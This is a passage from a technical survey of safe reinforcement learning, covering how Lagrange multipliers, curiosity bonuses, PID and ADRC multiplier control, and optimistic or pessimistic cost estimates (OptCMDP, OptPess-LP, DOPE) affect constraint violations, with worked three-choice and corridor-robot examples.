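*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) sets the cap by experiment. After training, the agent faces new tasks with its network fixed. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost, and rescales the results to sum to 1. After each episode, it adjusts λ according to whether the cost was above or below budget. The cap on λ therefore limits how far the agent can shift away from a risky action. If two actions differ by 1 in predicted cost, a cap of 2 limits the change in the odds between them to a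 factor of e², or about 7.4.

To choose the cap on λ, Kwon and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and took the largest one before the agent's return fell to 75% or less of its return at λ = 0. This gave a cap of 1 in a grid world, 10 in two of the robot environments and 30 in the other two. On average, λ peaked at between a quarter and a half of its cap. Adapting λ lowered the average cost in four of the five environments, compared with leaving it at zero. In the fifth, with a four-legged robot, it raised the average cost but reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21% to 18%.

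The 75% rule is a poor guide for an agent that is still exploring, because it protects return but does not take λ* into account. In the three-choice example without a bonus, the agent earns 2 at λ = 0 and 1 at any λ high enough to make it choose A, so the rule would exclude every value that enforces the budget. At β = 1, the return including the bonus falls from 4 to 1, so the rule fails again. If the rule counted only task reward there, the return at λ = 0 would be zero and the rule would give no guidance. The cap matters less in the work of Kwon and colleagues, because their policy had already learned from examples that took the remaining budget into account.

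### How sensitive training is to λ

Spoor and colleagues measured how much the choice of λ matters without a curiosity bonus. They trained PPO on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, using ten random seeds for each of a range of fixed λ values. The value at which the average cost crossed the budget, λ*, differed between tasks, and return dropped when λ was above it. To cover the useful range, they tested values up to 2 in the simplest task and up to 8 in one of the harder ones. A bonus weight that is small relative to λ in one task could therefore outweigh it in another.

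They also found that return rose almost in proportion to cost as they relaxed the budget. This resembles the three-choice example, where the agent always takes the risk if the multiplier is slightly below λ* and never does if it is slightly above. This near-proportional relationship may explain why small errors in λ had such large effects. Some of the variation between tasks may come from the scale of the rewards, which the 2025 experiments didn't normalise.

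A multiplier that followed the usual dual update matched the return of the best fixed multiplier in the two easier tasks and exceeded it in the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the path training takes. The multiplier starts at 0.001, so the agent first learns to earn reward and only later comes back within the budget. They also tested a version that responds to both the size of the latest violation and the accumulated total. The table shows the best return each method achieved within the budget and how often it exceeded the budget after first meeting it.

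| Task | Usual update: best return; time over budget | Added direct response: best return; time over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0; 45% | 47.8; 17% |
| Goal | 18.8; 47% | Never met the budget |
| Button | 5.2; 24% | 4.2; 27% |
| Push | 3.0; 21% | 3.6; 2% |

Neither rule was better in every task, although Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the more responsive version. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, similarly warns that a high starting value or step size for λ may lead to low reward, and a low one to constraint violations.

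A curiosity bonus makes it more dangerous to start the multiplier λ at a low value. In the three-choice example, an agent without a bonus that starts at λ = 0.001 takes the risk in every episode until λ passes 1. With a bonus, it does so until λ passes 3 at β = 1, and until λ passes 7 at β = 2.

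## What a changing bonus does to the multiplier

The right value of λ changes with the bonus, but the dual update responds only to measured cost, so λ starts to adjust only after the agent's cost has risen above or fallen below the limit.

With the same choices A, B and N, a budget of 0.1 and β = 1, N's bonus of 4 raises the right value of λ from 1 to 3. Suppose λ starts at 1 and the dual step is 0.05. Each N episode costs 1 and raises λ by 0.05 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.045, so the agent picks N for 45 episodes before λ passes 3.

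If the bonus then vanishes, the right value of λ is 1 again, but λ has reached 3.025, so the agent picks A every time. Each episode without cost lowers λ by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. λ therefore takes 405 episodes to return to 1, and during that time the agent never takes the risks that the budget allows.

The cautious phase is nine times as long as the burst because an episode can exceed the budget by 0.9 but fall short of it by at most 0.1. A tight budget therefore makes λ rise quickly and fall slowly. The delay in adjusting λ is dangerous when a bonus appears. After the bonus disappears, the delay only loses 0.1 of reward per episode, since always picking A earns 1 and the best permitted policy earns 1.1.

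The average cost hides the burst. The agent incurred a cost of 45 in 450 episodes, which is exactly 0.1 per episode. As long as λ stays above zero,

change in λ = η × (total cost − d × number of episodes),

so whenever λ returns to an earlier value, the average cost since then equals the budget. A designer who looks only at that average would conclude that the agent met its constraint, though a count of the overruns alone would come to 40.5.

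The critic can also add a delay. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus persists in the agent's value estimates after it has faded. The figure of 405 is for an agent that knows at once that N has lost its bonus. If the agent's estimate instead moves a tenth of the way towards the latest bonus on each visit, the agent must pick N seven more times before the estimate drops below 2 and B looks better. Each of those visits adds nine episodes of caution. A separate bonus critic avoids this delay if the designer ends the bonus by setting β to zero, but not if the bonus fades by itself.

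### A bonus that fades with each visit

A count bonus limits its own burst. Suppose N pays 4/√n on the nth visit.

| Visit to N | Bonus | λ | Value of N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.000 | 3.00 | N |
| 2 | 2.83 | 1.045 | 1.78 | N |
| 3 | 2.31 | 1.090 | 1.22 | N |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.135 | 0.87 | A |

The burst lasts 3 episodes instead of 45, and λ is back at 1 after another 27.

This protection depends on there being few dangerous novelties. If the agent can choose among 45 different options like N, it tries each one once. Every first visit yields 4, so the bonus it receives doesn't fade, and the burst again lasts 45 episodes. A robot in a large building with many unexplored hazardous rooms is closer to this case.

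### Why normalisation can keep a bonus from fading

Burda and colleagues divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of spread. This keeps the bonus on a steady scale, but it also removes some of the decline that would otherwise let λ fall.

Suppose a bonus is 1/√n after n visits, and the program divides it by the standard deviation of all the bonuses so far. Between the 100th and the 10,000th visit, the raw bonus falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the normalised bonus falls only from 0.76 to 0.41. If bonuses shrink everywhere together and the program estimates the standard deviation from recent bonuses instead, the divisor shrinks at the same rate and the normalised bonus doesn't fall. N would then keep its bonus of 4, λ would stay near 3, and the agent would use its permitted risk on N throughout training.

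Because the divisor is also shared across the environment, when the agent discovers a new area and the spread of the bonus grows, the normalised bonus drops everywhere else, including in places the agent hasn't visited recently. A designer can restore the fading by fixing the divisor after an initial period or by lowering β on a schedule.

### How much a bonus can change in total

The total change in a bonus over training matters because the available guarantees for changing rewards depend on it. For a count bonus, this total is easy to bound. N's bonus falls from 4 to 2.83, then to 2.31, then to 2, and so on. Adding up the decreases gives

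(4 − 2.83) + (2.83 − 2.31) + (2.31 − 2) + …

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total never exceeds 4, however long training lasts. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the total is at most S × A × H times the largest bonus.

The length of the burst depends on how many visits the agent can make before the bonus changes, as well as on the bonus's total change, so a bound on the total doesn't determine the length. The bonus that stayed at 4 and then vanished also changed by 4 in total, but it caused 45 episodes of overspending instead of 3.

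Prediction-error bonuses have no such bound, because they can rise again. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, attribute the changes in these bonuses to the weights of the model that computes them. If that model trains on a new area and gets worse at predicting an old one, the bonus for the old area goes back up. A bonus that switches between 1 and 2 once every hundred updates changes by a total of 100 over 10,000 updates, and by 1,000 over 100,000.

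### Guarantees for CMDPs with changing rewards

Some proofs cover CMDPs whose rewards, costs and dynamics change from one episode to the next. They measure the change in rewards with a variation budget,

B_r = Σ over episodes and steps of max |r_new − r_old|,

where the maximum is over all states and actions. Similar budgets cover changes in cost and in dynamics, and B is the sum. If only the bonus changes, the other budgets are zero. Regret in this setting is dynamic, which means that it compares each episode with the best permitted policy for that episode's rewards.

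The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) resets the policy to uniformly random actions at regular intervals. On a separate schedule, it discards old data, so its estimates use only recent episodes. With a million episodes and a total change of 8, the paper's formula for problems with few states gives a policy reset every 2,500 episodes. Each reset adds some risk, because random actions are a poor choice near a hazard.

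Ding and Lavaei's method requires knowing in advance B and how much the best policy changes over training. It also requires either a known safety slack in every episode or a known limit on how much the costs and dynamics change between restarts. A changing bonus fits the second option, with a limit of zero, because it leaves the costs and dynamics unchanged. Ding and Lavaei mention a similar case, in which an agent avoids collisions in a maze while chasing a moving target.

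Without a known slack, nothing bounds the right value of λ, so their dual update includes a term that pulls λ back towards zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d − ξλ)).

In the three-choice example with ξ = 0.1, this pull shortens the cautious phase from 405 episodes to 140, but it slows the rise, so the burst lasts 58 episodes instead of 45. The average cost over both phases is 0.29, almost three times the budget. Ding and Lavaei make ξ smaller for longer runs, which reduces this bias but weakens the pull.

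*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) divides training into frames and restarts its estimates at the end of each one. With a million episodes and a total change of 8, a frame lasts about 1,000 episodes. The multiplier moves only once per frame, so it can't respond to a burst until the frame is over. The algorithm enforces a slightly stricter constraint than the real one, which reduces the long-run violation to zero once training is long enough.

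When the total change is unknown, a second learning algorithm chooses among several guesses for it. That algorithm can't compare guesses by reward alone, because a guess that leads to unsafe behaviour may produce more reward. Wei and colleagues therefore don't count the reward from any stretch of training that violates the constraint.

The table shows how the bounds grow with the number of episodes K when there are few states and actions. For Ding and Lavaei, B includes the change in the best policy.

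| Method | Regret | Violation | Extra training to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known slack | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) | 8 times |
| Ding and Lavaei, known local change | K^(3/4) B^(1/3) | K^(3/4) B^(1/3) | 16 times |
| Wei and colleagues, B known | K^(4/5) B^(1/3) | 0 for large K | 32 times |
| Wei and colleagues, B unknown | K^(8/9) B^(1/3) | 0 for large K | 512 times |

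With the constants in the theorem, K would have to exceed 10^40 episodes before the guarantee of zero violation applied, even in the three-choice example. However, Wei and colleagues report that their algorithm met its constraint in a changing grid world where two earlier algorithms failed.

Bandits are decision problems with a single state, like the three-choice example, and theory for them comes closer to the case of a changing bonus with fixed costs. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) lets an adversary choose the rewards while costs keep a fixed distribution. If the adversary also chooses the costs, no algorithm can make average regret and average violation both go to zero. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) allows rewards and costs to change but measures how much they change, and its algorithm doesn't need that amount in advance.

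### Where these guarantees don't fit curiosity

These CMDP results assume that change comes from outside the agent, but a curiosity bonus changes as the agent visits states. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for the current bonuses, but a different policy would have visited other states and produced different bonuses. The comparison also counts the bonus as reward, so low regret doesn't imply good performance on the task.

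Restarts create a more practical problem. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues resets its visit counts at each restart. If a program used the same counts for a curiosity bonus, each restart would restore the bonus to full size, and N would cause another three-episode burst. The decreases would no longer cancel across training, because each frame could add as much as 4 to the total change. A larger total calls for shorter frames, which means more restarts and more change. Keeping separate counts for the bonus breaks this cycle.

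Creus Castanyer and colleagues deal more directly with the changes an agent causes in its own bonus by adding the visit counts to the state. N's bonus is then a fixed function of what the agent observes, and an ordinary learning algorithm can anticipate how the agent's visits will reduce the bonus. The right λ can still change, though. If counts carry over between episodes, later episodes offer less novelty and need a lower λ. Resetting the counts every episode allows λ to settle, but the bonus then never fades over training.

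### PID control of the multiplier

Another way to address lag is to change the dual update. Stooke and colleagues treat λ as the output of a controller, like the one that sets a heater's power from the room temperature. The ordinary dual update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. If cost rises and falls in a regular wave, λ grows as long as cost is above the budget, so λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does.

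The swings follow from the equations. Suppose a single number x describes the policy. Let F(x, t) be the return including the bonus at time t, and g(x) the cost minus the budget. Gradient steps on x and dual steps on λ then behave approximately like

x″ + (λg_xx − F_xx)x′ + ηg·g_x = F_xt,

where subscripts denote derivatives. This describes a weight on a spring. The term with x′ is friction, and the term with g pulls the policy back towards the budget. Stooke and colleagues analyse the case of a fixed reward, where the right-hand side is zero. A changing bonus adds the term on the right, which pushes the weight whenever the pull of the bonus on the policy changes. The bonus may also alter the friction through F_xx. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) concerns swings of this second type, which grow because the properties of the oscillator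 itself vary.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control sets

λ = max(0, K_P × error + K_I × accumulated error + K_D × latest rise in cost),

where the error is the measured cost minus the budget. The ordinary dual update is the case K_P = K_D = 0, with K_I as the step size η. The proportional part responds to the current error and adds friction, equal to K_P g_x² in the spring equation. The derivative part responds to rising cost even when cost is still below the budget.

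In the three-choice example, adding a proportional part with K_P = 1 shortens the first burst from 45 episodes to 25. If the bonus vanishes at that point, the cautious phase lasts 205 episodes instead of 405, because less error has accumulated. If the bonus stays, the proportional part disappears as soon as the agent picks A, λ drops by about 1, and the agent picks N again. Only accumulated error can keep λ high. PID control therefore suits brief bursts of novelty better than a bonus that persists.

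Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym robots. With the ordinary update, larger steps reduced the swings in cost, and large enough steps removed them, but returns fell because λ jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional part removed most of the swings at moderate step sizes and kept returns high. In four environments, it reduced the total overrun during training for all but the largest step sizes. The derivative part kept cost from overshooting the budget in the example they show.

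The gains K_P, K_I and K_D need tuning, a drawback that *CSPO* (2026) also notes. Tuning is harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) found stable tracking only in a narrow range of gains in one such task, so designs that combine a cost budget with a floor on task reward may also be hard to tune. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that swings also get worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state.

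### Active disturbance rejection control

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds two components to PID control. The first is an observer that estimates the combined effect on the cost of everything except λ, such as policy changes and noise, and adjusts λ to cancel it. A changing bonus would be part of this combined effect. The second is a target that replaces the fixed budget, starting at the current cost and tightening gradually. With a budget of 25, a tightening rate of 0.1 and a steady starting cost of 75, the target is about 62 after 10 updates and 27 after 50.

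The observer provably estimates disturbances more accurately than integral control at every frequency, and with less delay if its gain is high enough. The proof assumes a limit on how fast outside disturbances change. A bonus that jumps when the agent opens a new door would make that limit large.

The table shows the share of training on two simulated driving tasks in which cost exceeded the limit. PPO and TRPO learn only from newly collected experience, while TD3 reuses stored experience.

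| Task and algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Pushing a box, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| Reaching a goal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| Reaching a goal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC was better in every row, though barely in the last, and cost still exceeded the limit for much of training. The gradual target accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate test with PPO on the goal task, the violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the gradual target and 79% for PID. With a curiosity bonus, that target would usually be loosest when the bonus is largest. The method also needs tuning, since the violation rate in the same task ranged from 20% to 70% as one gain varied from 0.01 to 1.

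### Structural dual adaptation

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* removes the multiplier's memory. After each batch of episodes, the method computes λ afresh by minimising

τ log(average of e^((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2q),

where R and C are the return and cost of an episode, c is the batch's average cost, and τ and q are constants. Between zero and a cap, the solution satisfies

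λ = q(c + m − d),

where m is another average of cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high R − λC. If all episodes cost the same, then m = c and λ becomes positive once cost exceeds half the budget. With q = 0.1 and a budget of 25, λ is 0 at a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 3.5 at a cost of 30.

Since λ has no memory, it can fall as soon as a bonus disappears, so the agent avoids hundreds of cautious episodes. However, λ can now be high only while cost is high. In the case just described, the agent stays within budget only if the λ it needs is at most 2.5. A bonus that pushed the required value to 3.5 would hold cost at 30 for as long as the bonus lasted, whereas the ordinary update would eventually bring cost back to 25.

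The weighting may be an advantage when there is a curiosity bonus. If the designer includes the bonus in R, a novel and costly episode gets more weight in m. For example, in a batch of nine A episodes and one N episode, with τ = 1 and λ = 0, the weighted cost is 0.04 without a bonus and 0.69 with a bonus of 4. The multiplier would then respond directly to the bonus, before the agent picked N more often.

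On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, structural dual adaptation reduced the share of training over the limit from 38.7% to 6.7%, with almost the same final reward as the ordinary update. On a two-legged walker, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. A version that also began to penalise cost early, but used a fixed offset instead of the batch's average cost, was over the limit 24.8% of the time on the four-legged robot, so acting early explains only part of the gain. The method's average cost met the budget in all 18 settings of the HASARD benchmark, compared with 9 for PID and 3 for the ordinary update, though PID missed by no more than 5%.

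None of the main experiments behind PID control, ADRC or structural dual adaptation used a curiosity bonus. Achiam, who also worked on the PID method, covers curiosity and PID multipliers in separate parts of the same thesis. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* combines PID control with an intrinsic signal, but adds the signal to cost, not reward. The closest evidence is that the penalty method of Wolf and colleagues, which also has no memory, stayed steady while a novelty reward changed throughout training.

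### Slower decay, faster dual steps or a frozen bonus

A designer who keeps the ordinary dual update can still change how the bonus and λ move. Raising λ from 1 to 3 with a step size of 0.05 takes a total overrun of 2/0.05 = 40 however gradually the bonus grows, but a slower increase spreads that overrun over more episodes. Over 4,000 episodes, the overrun is 0.01 per episode, so the average cost is 0.11, whereas a sudden bonus makes every episode of the burst cost 1. Raising β gradually at the start of training is therefore useful when a single bad stretch would be unacceptable.

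Lowering the bonus slowly is less attractive than switching it off at once. If N's bonus falls from 4 to 2 over 4,000 episodes, λ can follow it with an average cost of 0.09. But the agent takes that risk on N throughout and earns about 0.91 in task reward per episode instead of 1.1, a total loss of 760. Switching the bonus off at once causes 405 cautious episodes and a total loss of about 40. A slow decay makes sense only if the agent still has something to discover. The designer could also reset λ to its value from before the bonus, but this will cause a new burst if that value is now too low.

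Larger dual steps reduce the overrun. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the agent picks N for 5 episodes and is then overcautious for 45. But larger steps also make λ noisier, since one unlucky episode now raises it by 0.45. This kind of fluctuation lowered returns when Stooke and colleagues used very large steps.

Freezing the bonus means computing it from old counts or an old predictor for a block of episodes, then updating it all at once. Within a block the reward is fixed, so λ has time to settle, and standard results for fixed rewards apply. Those results usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, and the bonus would have to change more slowly than λ.

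Freezing a count bonus can make things worse, because the bonus no longer shrinks as the agent collects it. If N's bonus stays at 4 for a block of 10 episodes, the agent picks N all 10 times instead of 3, and λ then takes 90 episodes to come back down. Freezing is more useful for a prediction-error bonus that fluctuates from one update to the next, as long as the blocks are short enough to keep the agent from collecting an outdated bonus in a dangerous place for long.

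## Bonuses on cost estimates: what the proofs require

Cost estimates can include a bonus too, either an optimistic one that lowers them where data are scarce or a pessimistic one that raises them. Researchers have proved guarantees for both choices, and for a third method that lowers the estimates but tightens the budget. Most of the proofs cover problems with few enough states and actions for the agent to count its visits to each.

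The algorithms follow a common pattern. Before every episode, they average past data to estimate the reward, cost and transition probabilities of each state-action pair. They also compute a confidence width

w = √(Z/n),

where n is the number of visits to the pair and Z grows slowly with the length of training and the certainty the designer wants. With high probability, no average is off by more than its width. The algorithms then add a multiple of w to the reward, which is the familiar count bonus, and either add a multiple of w to the cost or subtract one. Below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. In the proofs, the reward and cost of a single step lie between 0 and 1.

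### Lowering the cost estimates

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses four algorithms. One of them, OptCMDP-bonus, raises every reward estimate and lowers every cost estimate by the same bonus. Part of the bonus covers errors in the averages of reward and cost. The rest covers errors in the transition probabilities, and this part is multiplied by H because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect all the remaining steps. The algorithm then finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose optimistic cost is within budget, and runs it for one episode.

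Lowering the estimated costs keeps this planning problem solvable. Suppose costs vary from trip to trip, and the robot's first trip through the slow corridor costs 30 instead of the usual 10, while its first trip through the fast corridor costs 40. Based on these estimates, no policy meets the budget of 25. If the robot subtracts a width of 25 from both, the slow corridor appears to cost 5 and the problem has a solution. As long as each true cost is within the width of its estimate, a policy's optimistic cost is never above its true cost, so every policy that meets the budget under the true costs also meets it under the optimistic ones.

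The best permitted policy therefore passes too, and the policy that the algorithm chooses must look at least as good. The regret in an episode is at most the amount by which the optimistic estimate exceeds the chosen policy's true reward, which is a sum of widths along its path. Widths shrink as 1/√n, so their total grows as √K. Efroni and colleagues prove that total regret and total violation are both at most about H²√(S³AK), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound on average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes.

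Lowering the cost estimates causes the violation. Suppose the robot knows that the slow corridor costs 10, and its estimate for the fast one after n trips is 40 − 40/√n. The estimate stays below 25 for the first seven trips, so the robot takes the fast corridor eight times in a row, each time 15 over budget. After that it has to mix the two corridors. After 100 fast trips the estimate is 36, the robot takes the fast corridor in 58% of episodes, and its true expected cost is 27.3. After 10,000 fast trips the true expected cost is 25.2. Once the robot mixes, its expected overrun per episode is the width, 40/√n, times the share of fast trips. That share falls from about 95% towards 50% while the width shrinks as 1/√n, so the total overrun grows as √K in this case.

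OptCMDP-bonus solves a linear programme with about S × A × H variables before each episode, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. OptPrimalDual-CMDP, from the same work, uses a multiplier λ instead. It evaluates the current policy with the optimistic rewards and costs, shifts probability towards actions with a high value of reward minus λ times cost, and then updates λ using the optimistic cost. The designer has to cap λ at a value that depends on the safety slack. The algorithm also clips estimated future costs at zero, because subtracting a bonus at every step could otherwise make the total negative. OptCMDP-bonus cannot easily do this inside its linear programme, so its bound has a larger constant term.

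*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to problems with infinitely many states, provided that the rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. The constraint is a minimum on a safety score, so the optimistic bonus raises the score, which is equivalent to lowering a cost. The paper's algorithm, OPDOP, also achieves regret and violation that grow as √K, with bounds that depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. It caps the multiplier at 2H divided by the safety slack, so the designer needs to know the slack.

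### Signed and positive-part violation

The two algorithms of Efroni and colleagues have violation bounds of the same order in K, but the bounds measure different things. The guarantee for OptCMDP-bonus covers positive-part violation,

Σ max(0, cost of episode k − d),

which counts only the episodes over budget. The guarantee for OptPrimalDual-CMDP covers signed violation,

Σ (cost of episode k − d),

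where an episode below budget cancels one above it. Ding and colleagues also bound the signed kind.

The difference matters for any method whose multiplier oscillates. The corridor robot that alternates between costs of 40 and 10 has a signed violation of zero after every second episode. Its positive-part violation rises by 15 every second episode and reaches 7,500 after 1,000 episodes. A signed guarantee makes sense for something like energy use, where savings on one day can offset excess use on another, but it makes much less sense for collisions.

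Efroni and colleagues attribute the weaker guarantee to the known convergence theory for dual methods rather than to a loose step in their own proof. They left open whether a multiplier method could do better, and later work has shown that it can.

### The case for aggressive early exploration

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, go further, arguing that bold early exploration makes an agent safer later. Their setting is stricter than an episode budget because the constraint applies at every step and the positive-part violation is summed over steps. The agent knows no safe actions in advance, so some violations are unavoidable. Finding out early which actions are unsafe lets it stop taking them sooner.

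The LSVI-AE algorithm lowers the cost estimate of each action by a confidence width and applies a penalty only if the lowered estimate still exceeds the limit. An action therefore isn't penalized while its cost could plausibly be within the limit. The penalty factor never falls. It grows with every observed violation, and from the second episode on it is at least the number of episodes completed, so an action quickly becomes very unattractive once its lowered estimate exceeds the limit.

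Suppose the width after n tries is 2/√n. An action that exceeds the limit by 0.5 looks safe until the agent has tried it 17 times, for a total violation of 8.5. One that exceeds the limit by 0.1 looks safe for 401 tries, for a total of about 40. In K episodes, an action that exceeds the limit by 2/√K never looks unsafe, and trying it in every episode gives a total violation of 2√K. Wei and colleagues prove that violation grows no faster than √K for linear costs, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the hardest problems of this kind.

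In a test on a 10 by 10 grid with hazards, where the agent's moves sometimes went sideways, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward over 1,000 episodes as an agent without constraints, at a much lower cost. A version with an ordinary multiplier learned little. Neither comparison agent used pessimistic cost estimates, so the experiment doesn't show that bold exploration causes fewer violations than caution. The proof doesn't show this either, because it bounds the total violation for an agent that starts without knowing a safe action, and an agent that knows one can avoid violations altogether.

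### Raising the cost estimates

If the designer can supply a strictly safe policy, raising the cost estimates can keep every episode within budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves this for an algorithm called OptPess-LP, which adds (1 + SH)w to each cost estimate. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The SH covers the transitions, since the estimated probability of each of the S next states can be off by w, and each such error can change the future cost by up to Hw.

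With high probability, the raised cost of any policy is at least its true cost, so a policy that passes the test is safe. Early in training, the widths can be so large that no policy passes, so the algorithm runs the known safe policy, the baseline, until the baseline's raised cost is below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. After that, the algorithm solves a linear programme before each episode, as OptCMDP-bonus does.

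Pessimism invalidates the argument that bounded the regret of OptCMDP-bonus, because the best permitted policy may no longer pass the test. For the corridor robot, choosing a corridor by tossing a fair coin costs exactly 25, so if the robot adds any width to the cost of the fast corridor, this policy appears over budget. With a width of 4, the robot can go fast in only 44% of episodes, and it earns 6.65 instead of 7.

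The remedy is to enlarge the reward bonus until the best policy that still passes looks at least as good as the one the test excluded. For the robot, a bonus of 0.2w on the fast corridor is exactly enough. The factor 0.2 is also the right value of λ, because the width uses up budget and λ is the amount of reward each unit of budget is worth.

OptPess-LP multiplies its reward bonus by 1 + 4H/slack, where the slack is the budget minus the baseline's cost. The factor comes from mixing the best policy with the baseline:

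1. Let W be the total width that the best policy expects to meet in an episode. Its raised cost can exceed the budget by up to 2(1 + SH)W, half from the amount added and half because the averages themselves may be too high.
2. The baseline's raised cost leaves at least half the slack unused.
3. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability γ and the baseline otherwise therefore passes the test when γ = slack / (slack + 4(1 + SH)W).
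4. The best policy can earn at most H. To make up for following it only a fraction γ of the time, its reward needs an extra bonus of up to 4H(1 + SH)W/slack.

Adding the usual (1 + SH)w for errors in the reward estimate gives a total reward bonus of

(1 + SH)(1 + 4H/slack)w.

The resulting regret is at most about (H³/slack)√(S³AK), plus a term that grows with K only through logarithmic factors. Avoiding all violations multiplies the main term by H/slack compared with OptCMDP-bonus. Liu and colleagues also show that the designer doesn't need to know the baseline's cost, as long as the baseline is safe.

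### DOPE's three-state test

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) tests OptPess-LP on a problem with three states in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next one. Staying has a safety cost of 1, and moving has none. An episode has 6 steps, the budget is 3, and the baseline has an expected cost of 0.6, which leaves a slack of 2.4.

With S = 3 and H = 6, OptPess-LP raises costs by 1 + 18 = 19 widths. The reward bonus is 1 + 24/2.4 = 11 times as large, or 209 widths. If the baseline had a cost of 2.9, leaving a slack of 0.1, the reward bonus would be 4,579 widths.

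In this test, the regret of OptPess-LP grew linearly for a long time. Bura and colleagues found that the algorithm keeps choosing the baseline for long stretches, and they conclude that its reward bonus is too weak to balance its pessimism about cost. The formulas suggest that the pessimism itself causes the delay. The algorithm can't leave the baseline until the baseline's raised cost falls below 1.8, which requires the six penalties of 19w in an episode to total less than 1.2. With a million episodes and a 1% chance of failure, Z is about 26, and this takes at least 234,000 episodes. A larger reward bonus wouldn't shorten the wait, because it only affects which of the permitted policies scores best.

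Progress is still slow after that. A state-action pair the agent has never tried carries a penalty of about 97, and the baseline leaves only 1.2 of the budget, so the agent can try such a pair in at most about one episode in 80.

Bura and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE, also raises costs and enlarges the reward bonus, but with smaller factors and two separate widths. In the three-state test, it raises costs by 1 reward width plus 6 transition widths, and its reward bonus is 7.5 reward widths plus 15 transition widths. These factors aren't directly comparable with 19 and 209, because DOPE sums its transition width over all possible next states, and that width depends on how variable the outcomes have been.

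A fairer comparison is how many visits it takes for the penalty on a pair to fall to 0.2. With the same million episodes and 1% setting, OptPess-LP needs about 234,000 visits and DOPE about 13,500. Much of the difference is because every move in this test succeeds, which makes DOPE's transition width shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The gap would be smaller in a noisy environment.

DOPE also uses a form of optimism that affects the safety test. When it plans, it considers all transition probabilities consistent with the data and picks the most favourable, as does OptCMDP, the variant of OptCMDP-bonus without a transition bonus. This lets more policies pass the test. DOPE raises the estimated costs enough to cover the resulting error, so the chosen policy still meets the true budget with high probability. Its regret bound is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

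Averaged over 20 runs, DOPE had much lower regret than OptPess-LP in the three-state test, and neither exceeded the budget. The same happened in a second test, where a device streams media through a buffer of up to 20 packets and the budget limits its use of a fast connection. This test has 21 states and 10 steps, so OptPess-LP's factors are 211 on cost and 2,321 on reward. OptCMDP had low regret in both tests but exceeded the budget substantially. DOPE's regret was slightly lower with a less cautious baseline.

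### Moving the caution to the budget

Liu and colleagues also propose an algorithm for designers who know that a safe policy exists, and how much slack it has, but don't have the policy itself. OptPess-PrimalDual lowers each cost estimate by (1 + SH)w and adds the same amount to the reward. The reward bonus doesn't need the factor of 1 + 4H/slack, because lowered costs don't exclude good policies. All the caution is in a margin ε that tightens the budget to d − ε and shrinks roughly as 1/√k by episode k. The dual update becomes

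λ ← max(0, λ + optimistic cost + ε − d).

Each update raises λ by at least the optimistic cost plus ε minus d. Adding up these changes over training gives

total overrun ≤ total error in the cost estimates + final λ − total of the margins.

The first two terms on the right grow as √K. The margins also add up to a multiple of √K, and Liu and colleagues make them large enough to cancel that growth, leaving only a constant from the early episodes. The signed violation therefore stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, while regret has the same main term as for OptPess-LP.

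A bounded violation can still be very large. In the three-state problem, with a slack of 2.4 and a 1% chance of failure, the prescribed margin exceeds the whole budget throughout the first 5.8 million episodes. The margin falls to half the slack after about 38 million episodes, and only then does the proof start to control violations. Until then, the proof allows for the worst possible overrun of 3 in every episode. The guarantee also covers signed violations, so episodes with low costs can offset later overruns.

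### Bounds from 2026

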